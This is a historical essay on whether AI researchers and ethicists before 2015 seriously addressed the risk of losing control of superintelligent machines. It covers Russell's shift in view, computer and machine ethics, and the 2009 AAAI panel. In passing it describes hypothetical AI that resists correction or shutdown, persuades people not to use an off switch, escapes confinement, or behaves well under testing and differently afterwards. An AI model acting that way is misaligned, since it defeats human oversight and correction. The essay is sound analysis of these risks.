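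The textbook also didn't identify any group of researchers responsible for the question. In the technical chapters, students learned methods they could go on to improve, and they could read published research to see what others had tried. Chapter 26 contained a list of worries, the names of a few writers and some essay questions. Several of the people it cited, including Good, Vinge and Asimov, were not AI researchers. A student alarmed by the passage would have had trouble finding a supervisor, a course or a standard problem to start on.

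### Russell's change of mind

Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he had become convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important question facing humanity. This view was very different from that of the 2010 textbook, and he doesn't say which argument persuaded him.

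Stuart Russell says he first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He named five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including everyone dying, eternal life and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He chose the arrival of superintelligent AI, because it might prevent physical catastrophes and make some of the other events possible. He said that there would be pandemonium if aliens wrote to say they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, but that the response to superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

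Russell had put the question to his colleagues earlier that year, in a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he called success the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". The speakers included Henry Kautz, a recent president of the AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. Russell asked them what the best and worst cases were, whether the solutions were technical or social, and what researchers should do now. He thanked a journal for paying for the session. So AI researchers did discuss the question at their main conference before 2015, with money from their own field, although the discussion was brief and Russell had organised it himself.

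Russell later proposed changing how researchers design AI. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He argues that this will become untenable because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people really want, which should make them more likely to defer to people. Unlike Minsky's machine, which has a reason to resist correction, a machine that is uncertain about its task has a reason to let its owner correct it.

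In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig moved some of the discussion to the first chapter, in a section on the risks and benefits of AI. They also added safety to the title of the chapter on philosophy and ethics, which is still near the end. *Lecture 27*, part of an online course based on the new edition, includes AI safety and alignment among its aims. The lecture allows one hour for the whole chapter, including the Turing test, bias, privacy and weapons.

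## Computer ethics and machine ethics before 2015

AI's leading textbook described the danger but named no researchers whose job was to study it. Two branches of applied ethics seem like natural places for philosophers to have taken it up. Computer ethicists study how people should build and use computers, while machine ethicists try to make machines that act on ethical principles. Both fields had professors, conferences and edited collections before 2015, but most of their members were working on other problems.

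### Weizenbaum and his critics

A fierce public argument about the ethics of AI began before computer ethics or machine ethics was an established field. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote a simple program that imitated a therapist, and he was disturbed that people responded as if it understood them. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accused AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question what their work did to humanity.

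A Stanford computer scientist, Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the 280 pages to an informal argument:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe every part of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers work that requires understanding and empathy.

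This is an argument against handing human judgement to machines, and it would apply equally to a machine that obeyed every order. Weizenbaum thought a computer that counselled patients exactly as its programmers intended would still teach them to see themselves as objects. People who fear AI catastrophe worry instead about losing control. Handing over decisions can also lead to a loss of control, as in Michie's automated city.

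Weizenbaum accepted two ideas that could support the fear of catastrophe. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own statement that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. He added that its intelligence would always be partly alien to ours, because it would learn about the world from different experiences. He inferred that people should not let it decide certain human affairs, which assumes that people will still be making that choice. He also wanted scientists to give up projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. That rule would cover a machine that might escape control, but Buchanan objected that it would cover almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport.

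McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy blamed the book's positions on "new left" politics and told outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind them. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with therapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does harm as well, and concluded that it was no wonder they talked past one another. He listed five claims that McCarthy attributed to the book. None concerned machines escaping control, a danger McCarthy had raised in his private letter of 1972.

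The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, came closer to describing the danger while defending AI. In a review for the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) wrote that people should let complex programs evolve, because human authors could hardly write detailed solutions to some of the harder problems. He warned against trusting such a program just because its designers had been intelligent, and said it would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". This is good advice when people can survive and correct a program's mistakes, but it gives no protection if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

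Michie also reviewed the book, and Powell notes that many of the men who had met at Villa Serbelloni became outspoken critics of Weizenbaum. In 1984 Michie and Weizenbaum debated on British television. Tebbutt (1984), in the trade magazine column *Good Data Going Bad*, called the programme dreadful and complained that neither man had used his time effectively. Broadly, Michie was there to defend AI and Weizenbaum to attack it. Given Michie's efforts after 1972, the two had more in common than these roles suggest.

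### Moor's definition

Computer ethics became an academic subject over roughly the same period. The philosopher Walter Maner named it in the 1970s, and an influential textbook appeared in 1985. That same year, James Moor's paper *What Is Computer Ethics?* gave an influential definition of the field as analyzing what computers are and how they affect society, and making and justifying policies for their ethical use.

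Moor explained that computers give people new powers, often with no policy for using them, which he called a policy vacuum. People often also lack the concepts to fill it. Before they can protect computer programs, for example, they must decide whether a program is an idea, which nobody can own, or something more like a text or a process. Moor expected many such vacuums because computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything describable as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He therefore expected computers to spread everywhere and change the nature of the activities they were used for. In the American election of 1984, television networks announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. That raised the question of what a fair election is, whereas people had previously asked only how well computers counted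 votes.

A machine more capable than any person would surely create a policy vacuum, so AI catastrophe falls within this definition. But Moor wrote of policies for the *use* of computers, which suggests people deciding what to do with a tool, and a machine that resists its owners is no longer a tool in that sense.

Moor came closest to the problem of control when he discussed how much of a computer's work is invisible. Programmers build values into programs without noticing. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never produced several independent faults at once, which is what happened in the real plant. Computers also do calculations that are too large for anyone to check. His example was the four colour conjecture in mathematics, which a team at the University of Illinois proved in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. He pointed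 out that the military used computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The computers might be wrong and there might be no time to check them, but deciding without them might be even more dangerous. He asked what the policy on trusting such calculations should be, but did not answer.

Wiener had worried in 1960 about the same combination of speed and irrevocable decisions. Moor discussed both parts of Wiener's argument, unchosen values and speed, but treated them as separate problems and did not consider a machine that combined them.

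### What the field studied

In 1985, Deborah Johnson published the textbook *Computer Ethics* and an anthology, edited with John Snapper, that gives a fair sample of the field's interests. *Computer Ethics 1985*, a Joho the Blog post by a former philosophy professor who had taught from the anthology, describes its five parts: codes of conduct for computer professionals, responsibility (mostly legal liability), privacy and security, computers and power, and the ownership of software. The part on power includes an extract from Weizenbaum. None of the parts is about machines escaping human control.

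The closest discussion is Moor's chapter "Are There Decisions Computers Should Not Make?" Moor thought the issue was how well computers decide compared with people. He wrote that AI researchers had not yet shown that computers would one day match people at most kinds of intellectual activity, but he left the possibility open. Before letting a computer decide something, he wanted to know what it was competent to do, how anyone had demonstrated this, and why it would serve our goals better than a person would. These tests are sensible for a medical program but harder to apply to a machine more capable than its examiners, because it could perform well in a test and behave differently afterwards.

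Johnson thought that computers gave familiar ethical questions a new twist. That view directs attention to privacy, property and professional duty, where philosophers had theories to apply, and away from a danger without close precedents. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), she did acknowledge harms, including secret monitoring, "more heinous weapon systems" and the loss of human contact, but these all result from what people do with computers.

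*Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, the opening chapter of a later edition of her textbook, begins with scenarios about a virtual rape, social networking and radio tags in elderly care. Its outline tells students to reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. This usefully corrects the idea that nobody can choose which machines to build, but a student could easily conclude that people who talk about machines taking over are simply making the determinist's mistake.

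Computer ethicists had meanwhile come to regard Wiener as their field's founder, although Moor's article does not mention him. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum did most to establish this history, drawing especially on *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which Wiener discussed what automatic machines would do to work, freedom and justice. These topics were close to the field's own questions, but Wiener's fear of a machine with the wrong purpose was not. Buchanan had read Wiener just as selectively in 1976. He thought Wiener had raised Weizenbaum's concerns in a less inflammatory way, and quoted *God and Golem, Inc.* on giving people and computers the tasks that suit each. He recommended research on programs that could explain their reasoning to a manager, who could then take responsibility for the result. He did not discuss Wiener's warning that the manager might be too slow to step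 in.

### A program that refuses orders

Computer ethicists studied people's conduct, but some computer scientists wanted to build ethics into the machine itself. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington issued what they called a "call to arms". The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni asked how to stop machines from harming people while obeying orders. This was Wiener's question, though they illustrated it with smaller accidents, such as a software agent deleting irreplaceable files when its owner tells it to free some disk space.

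Their agent is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. The owner gives it a list of conditions that it must not disturb. If a condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every step of the plan. The agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. One condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Suppose the agent considers deleting a file called paper.tex to free some space. It compares the effect of the deletion with the condition and finds a conflict if the file has no copy on tape. It then has four options:

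- It may ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. This fails here, because the file exists.
- If the harmful effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the agent may make sure that they don't arise. This fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
- It may make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another plan.

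If every possible plan would break the condition, the agent refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker kind of condition, which the agent may break while it works but should restore at the end, for example by compressing files again after reading them. A direct order overrides these weaker conditions. The checks add little work per step, but ruling out plans may force the planner to search longer for an acceptable one.

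The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the world, that its actions always have the expected effects, and that nothing changes except through the agent. Weld and Etzioni stated these assumptions and named weakening them as the most important open problem. The third assumption matters most for loss of control, because if only the agent acts, nobody can try to switch it off, and the question of whether it would resist can't arise.

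An owner could add the condition that the off switch must keep working. The agent would then leave the switch alone, but it could still persuade people not to use it, as the machine did in Good's 1970 story. In general, the owner has to think of every kind of harm in advance, which is feasible for an agent that can only move and delete files. But the list of possible harms grows with the number of things the agent can do, and an agent more intelligent than its owner could find harmful plans the owner had never imagined.

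Weld and Etzioni did not formalise the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent that tried to prevent all harm might refuse useful work and spend its time looking for dangers, and they guessed users would find it extremely annoying.

Other researchers did respond to the call to arms, though slowly. Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) as a response to it at a workshop in Seattle.

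### Learning ethics from cases

Machine ethics became a named field in the 2000s, largely through the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. They helped organise an AAAI symposium on it in autumn 2005. *The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the meeting, described the field's ultimate goal as creating an ethical machine. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, distinguished the field from computer ethics, which had traditionally dealt with how people use machines. They wanted to ensure that machines behave acceptably towards people and perhaps other machines.

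The Andersons' method starts from the theory that people have several basic duties, none of which always overrides the others. Philosophers who hold this theory have trouble saying what to do when duties conflict. To address this, the Andersons adapted a method used by the philosopher John Rawls, with a computer generalising from cases. As they explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, Rawls generalised from intuitions about particular cases, tested the result on further cases, and repeated this until principle and intuition agreed.

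One of their examples is a patient who refuses a treatment that would help. A nurse can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. People score each option from −2 to +2 on how far it respects autonomy, avoids harm and does good. Ethicists say which option is right in a few cases where they agree. The program then looks for a rule, based on the differences between the options' scores, that picks only the right option in every one of those cases. The rule it found was to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The program can apply this rule to new cases.

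Anderson and Anderson claimed only that their method works in a limited domain. People have already chosen the duties, scored the options and reduced the decision to two possibilities. If the rule is wrong, the nurse can ignore it. The method also depends on the machine following whatever principle it learns. A designer cannot use it to check whether a machine that can alter itself will keep that principle, or whether one that can deceive people merely appears to follow it. A far more capable machine would have options that no ethicist had judged, and a rule that fits every known case may give terrible answers about them.

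In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson (2005) suggested starting with a program that advises people on ethics rather than with a powerful machine, partly because this would avoid deciding the machine's ethical status. Such an adviser also leaves the final decision to a person, which makes it much safer than a machine that acts alone. Later, in *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson wrote about robots that look after elderly people and face everyday dilemmas.

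Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen brought much of this work together in *Moral Machines* (2009). They compared giving machines explicit ethical theories with letting them learn morality from experience, and favoured combining the two. They also predicted that within a few years a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophic incident, by which they meant an accident far smaller in scale than human extinction. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves and others, nevertheless covers both their book and Yudkowsky's work.

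### Whether ethical machines would be safe

Around 2012, people who worried about superintelligence argued that machine ethics could not make it safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called machine ethics the wrong approach. He argued that people disagree about ethics, and even people with good principles sometimes do terrible things, so a machine that had learned human ethics might do the same with far more power. He wanted engineers to concentrate on safety instead, for example by confining advanced systems and proving they would remain safe as they improved themselves.

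Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both of MIRI, made a more specific objection. They compared a superintelligent machine to an enormously powerful genie that takes its instructions literally. A machine told to maximise human pleasure might rewire people's brains so that they felt constant pleasure and did nothing else. They went through the main moral theories and argued that such a machine, carrying out any one of them, would produce results almost nobody wants. Russell and Norvig's machine that kills everyone to minimise suffering illustrates the same problem.

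This is a convincing objection to giving a superintelligent machine a simple moral theory and letting it act, but it has less force against the Andersons' machines. If a reminder robot applies a slightly wrong principle, a patient may take a pill late, and somebody can correct the robot. Machine ethicists could also answer that they had never offered a method for superintelligence. Weld and Etzioni had used a simple planner because Asimov's kind of robot brain could not yet be built, and Susan Anderson had proposed starting with an adviser.

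Those answers defend the field's research but concede that it did not address the danger. Some writers on machine ethics accepted this. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He thought that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure that intelligent machines were good for society.

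Yampolskiy's alternative also had problems. Proving that a machine is safe requires defining safety, which raises some of the same questions about what people value. Confining the machine avoids those questions only while the confinement works, and Vinge had already argued that a fast enough machine would talk its way out.

### Whether it was their question

Catastrophe seems to have had a small place in the field's main collections. Among the first twelve titles in the proceedings of the 2005 symposium, as listed by AAAI (2005), several concern ethical theory and one describes a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. None mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, though a paper may discuss a danger that its title doesn't name. The large collection that the Andersons edited for Cambridge University Press in 2011 did include a chapter by J. Storrs Hall on self-improving machines.

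At least one person tried to put superintelligence on the symposium's programme. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He feared that such machines would end the rough equality of intelligence among people, and with it the trend towards social equality. The organisers rejected the paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed the rejection on poor reviewing. He also complained that all but one of the papers on implementing ethics relied on logic and that the symposium had neglected reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards.

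Hibbard was not a neutral judge of his own rejection, and the reviewers may have found the paper weak. The organisers offered him a poster, so they evidently did not rule out the subject. His complaint about methods was a good one. McCarthy's machine with the reward button was dangerous because it learned from rewards, and researchers who wrote ethical rules in logic had less reason to notice that danger.

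Researchers in both fields gave sustained attention to the questions they had chosen. Moor was a philosophy professor, Johnson's textbook went through several editions, and later computer ethicists argued about Moor's policy vacuums for decades. Machine ethicists had their symposium, a special issue of a journal in 2006 and the Cambridge collection. They also had funding. Weld and Etzioni drew on grants from the National Science Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research, and according to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, the naval office announced another $7.5 million in 2014 for research on the ethics of autonomous robots.

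Computer ethicists had little to do with AI catastrophe, but whether machine ethicists worked on it is less clear. They asked how to stop a machine from doing harm while it follows orders, and keeping a superintelligence safe is partly a harder version of that problem. The encyclopedia article counts Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a book about machine ethics. But *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* leaves both branches of ethics out of its account of the years before 2014, which goes from Good and Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

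The second boundary fits the work better. Someone paid to study machine ethics could have spent a career on care robots without asking whether machines might take control, and colleagues would not have considered the work incomplete. Good had used the phrase "ethical machine" in 1982 for the much harder problem of designing an ultraintelligent one. The field that later adopted similar terms mostly studied machines that a nurse or a computer user could overrule.

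By 2014, ethicists had published careful reasons for their views on privacy, liability and the design of ethical robots, but most had not offered a view on whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. An outsider who worried about AI catastrophe that year was therefore not rejecting a conclusion that ethicists had reached.

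## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

Few ethicists had asked whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, but the main professional society for AI researchers took up the question in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. If AI researchers reached a considered verdict on AI catastrophe before 2015, this panel is the most likely place to find it.

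### The charge and the members

AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and what would follow, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. It asked the members to address worries about a possible "loss of human control" over intelligent machines, and named Good's writings on the intelligence explosion and Vinge's on the singularity. It also asked them to separate "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain autonomous machines.

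The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden were among them. A few members had written about related questions. Oren Etzioni helped write the 1994 "call to arms" on Asimov's First Law, Milind Tambe responded to it, and Alan Mackworth co-wrote the 2010 textbook that mentioned machines acting beyond our control.

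They worked in three subgroups:

- David McAllester's, on the pace of AI, people's concerns about it, control and guidelines
- Tambe's, on the nature and timing of disruptive advances
- David Waltz's, on ethical and legal challenges

By the time the chairs reported, they called Tambe's subject "shorter-term challenges". So although the panel's title referred to long-term futures, only McAllester's subgroup dealt mainly with loss of control. That subgroup had about eight people if the chairs divided the members evenly.

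After several months of email and telephone discussion, the panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's photograph of the meeting shows 19 members, without Etzioni or Mackworth. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975, after halting some experiments that moved genes between organisms, and their meeting led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) said they had hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report. They thought the two situations were otherwise very different, because the biologists had suddenly gained a new power, while progress in AI had been steady and, by many researchers' account, somewhat disappointing.

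Horvitz explained his motives in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some statement because so many technologists and worried people were talking about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion", he said, and he compared the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture. He evidently doubted the more dramatic predictions, but he said the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from a technological catastrophe, and suggested that researchers might do some of their work in a high-security laboratory.

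### What the chairs reported

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August 2009 and gave McAllester's subgroup four paragraphs. These begin with the subgroup's view that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of AI. The chairs described two such outcomes: the utopia that Ray Kurzweil and others expected from a singularity, and a catastrophe, which the chairs associated with popular novels and films about robots that escape control.

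The chairs then reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The members nevertheless felt that research on understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour would be valuable for minimising surprises. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms. The chairs wrote that such technical work would probably clarify how likely these events were and what risks they carried. The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

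The last two suggestions are hard to reconcile. Someone can think an event unlikely and still want to study it, but the subgroup proposed to reassure the public before anyone had done the studies, when some members thought that even the central term needed a better definition.

The chairs also gave no probability or dates. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, over the next twenty years or all of the future. These differences matter when the possible outcome is extinction. Even a 1% chance of killing the roughly 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 comes to 68 million expected deaths.

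Doubting that an intelligence explosion will occur is not a reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI. Neither Wiener's war game nor Michie's automated city involved machines that design better machines, so the panel needed separate reasons for dismissing such cases.

The panel was more cautious about crime. Members of Tambe's subgroup imagined malicious software that would learn about its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such software, but the panel still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". It could have applied the same reasoning to loss of control, and partly did so by supporting research on verification, but it also proposed telling the public not to worry about that danger. Malicious software was easier to picture because criminals already used computers.

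Much of the rest of the report concerns problems that computer ethicists would have recognised. Tambe's subgroup wanted research on privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning, and on smooth transitions between automatic and human control. Waltz's subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when machines show feelings they don't have.

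### Whether it was a considered verdict

The panel easily meets the requirement that somebody pose the question explicitly, because AAAI asked specifically about loss of human control. Neither the panel's charge nor its interim report mentions human extinction, but the chairs referred to catastrophe, and a permanent loss of control would count as one.

The panel also represented the field reasonably well, far better than Samuel had in 1960 or the ten men at Villa Serbelloni in 1972. A professional society had appointed it, and its members were prominent in many branches of AI. But AAAI's president chose them, the society's members did not vote on the findings, and the two chairs wrote the interim report in their own names. They did not say how many panellists shared the "overall" scepticism or whether anyone dissented.

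Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published *Moral Machines*, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that no members of the machine ethics community had attended. This is a fair complaint about the discussion of ethics, and the chairs themselves recommended engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in future. It matters less for catastrophe, which most machine ethicists were not studying. On that subject, the more important absentees were Omohundro and Yudkowsky, whose 2008 papers Russell and Norvig would cite in their next edition. The panel did not need to include them, but it did need to address their arguments.

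It is hard to tell whether the panel did so. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the participants "reviewed prior writings" about an intelligence explosion, but did not list them. The only writers they named on either side were Kurzweil, an optimist, and Asimov, a novelist. They did not mention Good or Vinge, though AAAI's charge had. They also did not discuss the argument, which Wiener had published half a century earlier, that a machine could do harm by pursuing the goal its designers gave it. The members may have read all of this and discussed it well, but the report does not show whether they did.

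The interim report clearly fails the requirement to publish reasons, because it contains no argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely or that people would remain in control. The closest it comes is the remark about slow progress, which the chairs made to contrast their situation with that of the biologists. Slow progress is a reason to expect the danger later, but not a reason to expect that people could control a superintelligent machine once somebody had built it. The subgroup evidently thought it had a rationale, since it proposed to share it with the public. The omission is excusable in a short interim summary if a full report follows.

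The panel faced some questions from colleagues. The chairs and six members presented highlights in a one-hour briefing at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, on 15 July 2009, according to the programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. The listed speakers included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control. AAAI also gave an email address for comments.

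### The final report

AAAI seems never to have published a final report from the panel. The *New York Times* said in July 2009 that a report would appear later that year, and in August the chairs wrote that it had "not yet" appeared. Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, republished in 2012 as a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, still has that sentence in its abstract, but they may simply have left the old wording alone. AAAI's own page is better evidence. In 2026 the only panel material it offered was the chairs' interim report, the slides from the July briefing and a reference to the newspaper article.

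An outsider deferring to the panel therefore has its conclusion but not its reasoning. Even so, if 25 well-informed people spend months on a question and most end up sceptical, the rest of us should probably become somewhat more sceptical too. But we can't check whether they answered the best arguments, or whether their reasons still hold after the technology has changed.

Two comments follow the chapter in the 2012 collection. In one, the AI researcher Itamar Arel thought that the panel's findings reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which led people to think only of the narrow systems they already had. He argued that a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and mentioned deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as one promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and ask how long people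 could control them, and whether a conflict of interests might lead to catastrophe. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

Arel shrewdly explained the panel's mood and identified the technique that would soon change it, though he did not show that the panel was wrong about the probabilities.

Vinge wrote the other comment and was surprisingly friendly. He agreed with the panel that it was important to help people and machines work together, which he considered the best way to secure a good outcome. He thought the singularity differed from climate change because people would join the effort mostly for happy reasons. "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this", he wrote. AAAI had named him as a source of the worry, but his reply shows that expecting a singularity doesn't necessarily mean fearing it.

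### What the members said

McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers would definitely out-think people eventually and could do so within a couple of decades, though he would not commit himself to a date. Fortnow reported the conversation in *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the end of July 2009. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers. Then a computer would turn itself into a better version of itself, which would do the same, in an "AI chain reaction".

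This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, and a month later the chairs reported "overall skepticism" about it. The word "overall" leaves room for McAllester's dissent, but nothing in the interim report suggests that a dissenter led the relevant subgroup. Fortnow's account is second-hand and brief, and he does not say whether McAllester thought the chain reaction was dangerous. Fortnow himself believed that the singularity would never happen and that people think in ways computers never can, though several of his readers pressed him to say what those ways were.

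Boden seems to have left no account of the panel. Asked in Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016) whether AI could surpass human intelligence, she answered "in principle, probably", because there is nothing magical about the brain. So at least two panel members, whatever doubts they may have had, did not think superhuman machines were impossible.

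Mitchell told the *New York Times* that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the computer scientist who wanted a moratorium, were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the threat to privacy from the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting about people's lives.

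Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University gave some reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion when he spoke to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its notes as *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He did not rule out a chain reaction of improving machines, but saw no evidence that one was likely. He said most learning systems could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, an office assistant he had helped to build, filled its disks in about a week. Very few researchers were working on how a machine should decide what to forget.

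The interim report lacked this kind of reason, and publishing one matters because critics can then answer it. A critic could reply that engineers can fix full disks by buying more or by writing a program that discards what it doesn't need. Full disks explain why the systems of the 2000s would not run away, but give little reason to think later ones wouldn't. Dietterich seems to have been aware of the limits of his expertise. He compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been the right people to judge whether others would use it to set speed records or to build bombers. He called the panel's meeting interesting but said that it "did not produce many concrete results", and that these questions needed much more investigation.

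Selman looked back on the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. He wrote that the members had generally felt that developments in AI called for "careful study but no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically. Machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Thrun's driverless car had crossed the desert more or less blind in 2005, but robots could now feed what they perceived into planning and reasoning methods developed decades earlier. Selman attributed much of this to deep neural networks, an advance that nobody had predicted and many researchers had given up on.

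Selman's account differs from the interim report because "no high urgency" is a judgement about when something will happen, while "low likelihood" is about whether it will happen at all. If the panel mostly meant that the danger was far off, its reassurance depended on a forecast of slow progress, and Selman was saying that forecast had failed. He may have remembered the mood of 2009 differently once his own views had changed. Either way, one of the two people who wrote the interim report no longer treated it as a guide to what AI researchers thought.

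The panel had some successors. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence back to it. Experts compile a report every five years for this long-running Stanford University project. But the study began only in 2014, and there is little sign that AAAI kept working on loss of control in the intervening years. When Russell put the question to the international AI conference in 2013, Thrun was the only speaker who had served on the panel. Another speaker, Bryson (2013), recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* about 45 minutes of real discussion, "intense but cordial".

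### A fuller report in 2025

AAAI convened a comparable panel fifteen years later, and this one finished its work. Francesca Rossi, the society's president, invited 24 researchers, seven of whom had served on the 2008–2009 panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Tambe and Peter Stone. They held monthly calls from the summer of 2024 and met for a day in January 2025. AAAI (2025) published the resulting report, *Future of AI Research*, that March. Its 17 chapters include one on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Smith (2025) noted in *Report on the future of AI research* that each chapter covers the history of its topic, the current state of research, the open problems and the opinions of the wider community. To gather those opinions, the panel surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them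 academics.

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led the chapter on ethics and safety. They quoted Turing's remark about machines taking control and set out the basic argument that AI could lead to catastrophe, which is that objectives are hard to specify and almost any system would have reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. They gave references and answered the objection that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important. They also asked whether there is still hope of formally verifying a system's safety now that AI relies on neural networks. The earlier panel had recommended research on this kind of verification.

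The chapter is only a few pages long and, like its predecessor, does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. But a critic can see which argument Conitzer and Russell had in mind and say where it goes wrong. The 2009 interim report did not give critics a specific argument to answer.

The survey is a weaker guide to current opinion than it was when it came out. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures in mathematics, and many might answer differently now. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. A smaller group wanted to halt AGI research until people had a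 way to control it fully, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025).

Conitzer and Russell also explained why their field had neglected such questions. AI had gone through several "winters", when researchers lost funding and respect because they had promised too much. Many people in machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". The community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role. This is close to an admission, in a report by the field's main society, that AI researchers had left the question to others. The explanation is not independent evidence, since they cited only a 2016 essay by Conitzer for it, and Russell had been saying similar things for years. Still, seven members of the earlier panel put their names to the report, and they would have known if their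 own work in 2009 had settled the matter.

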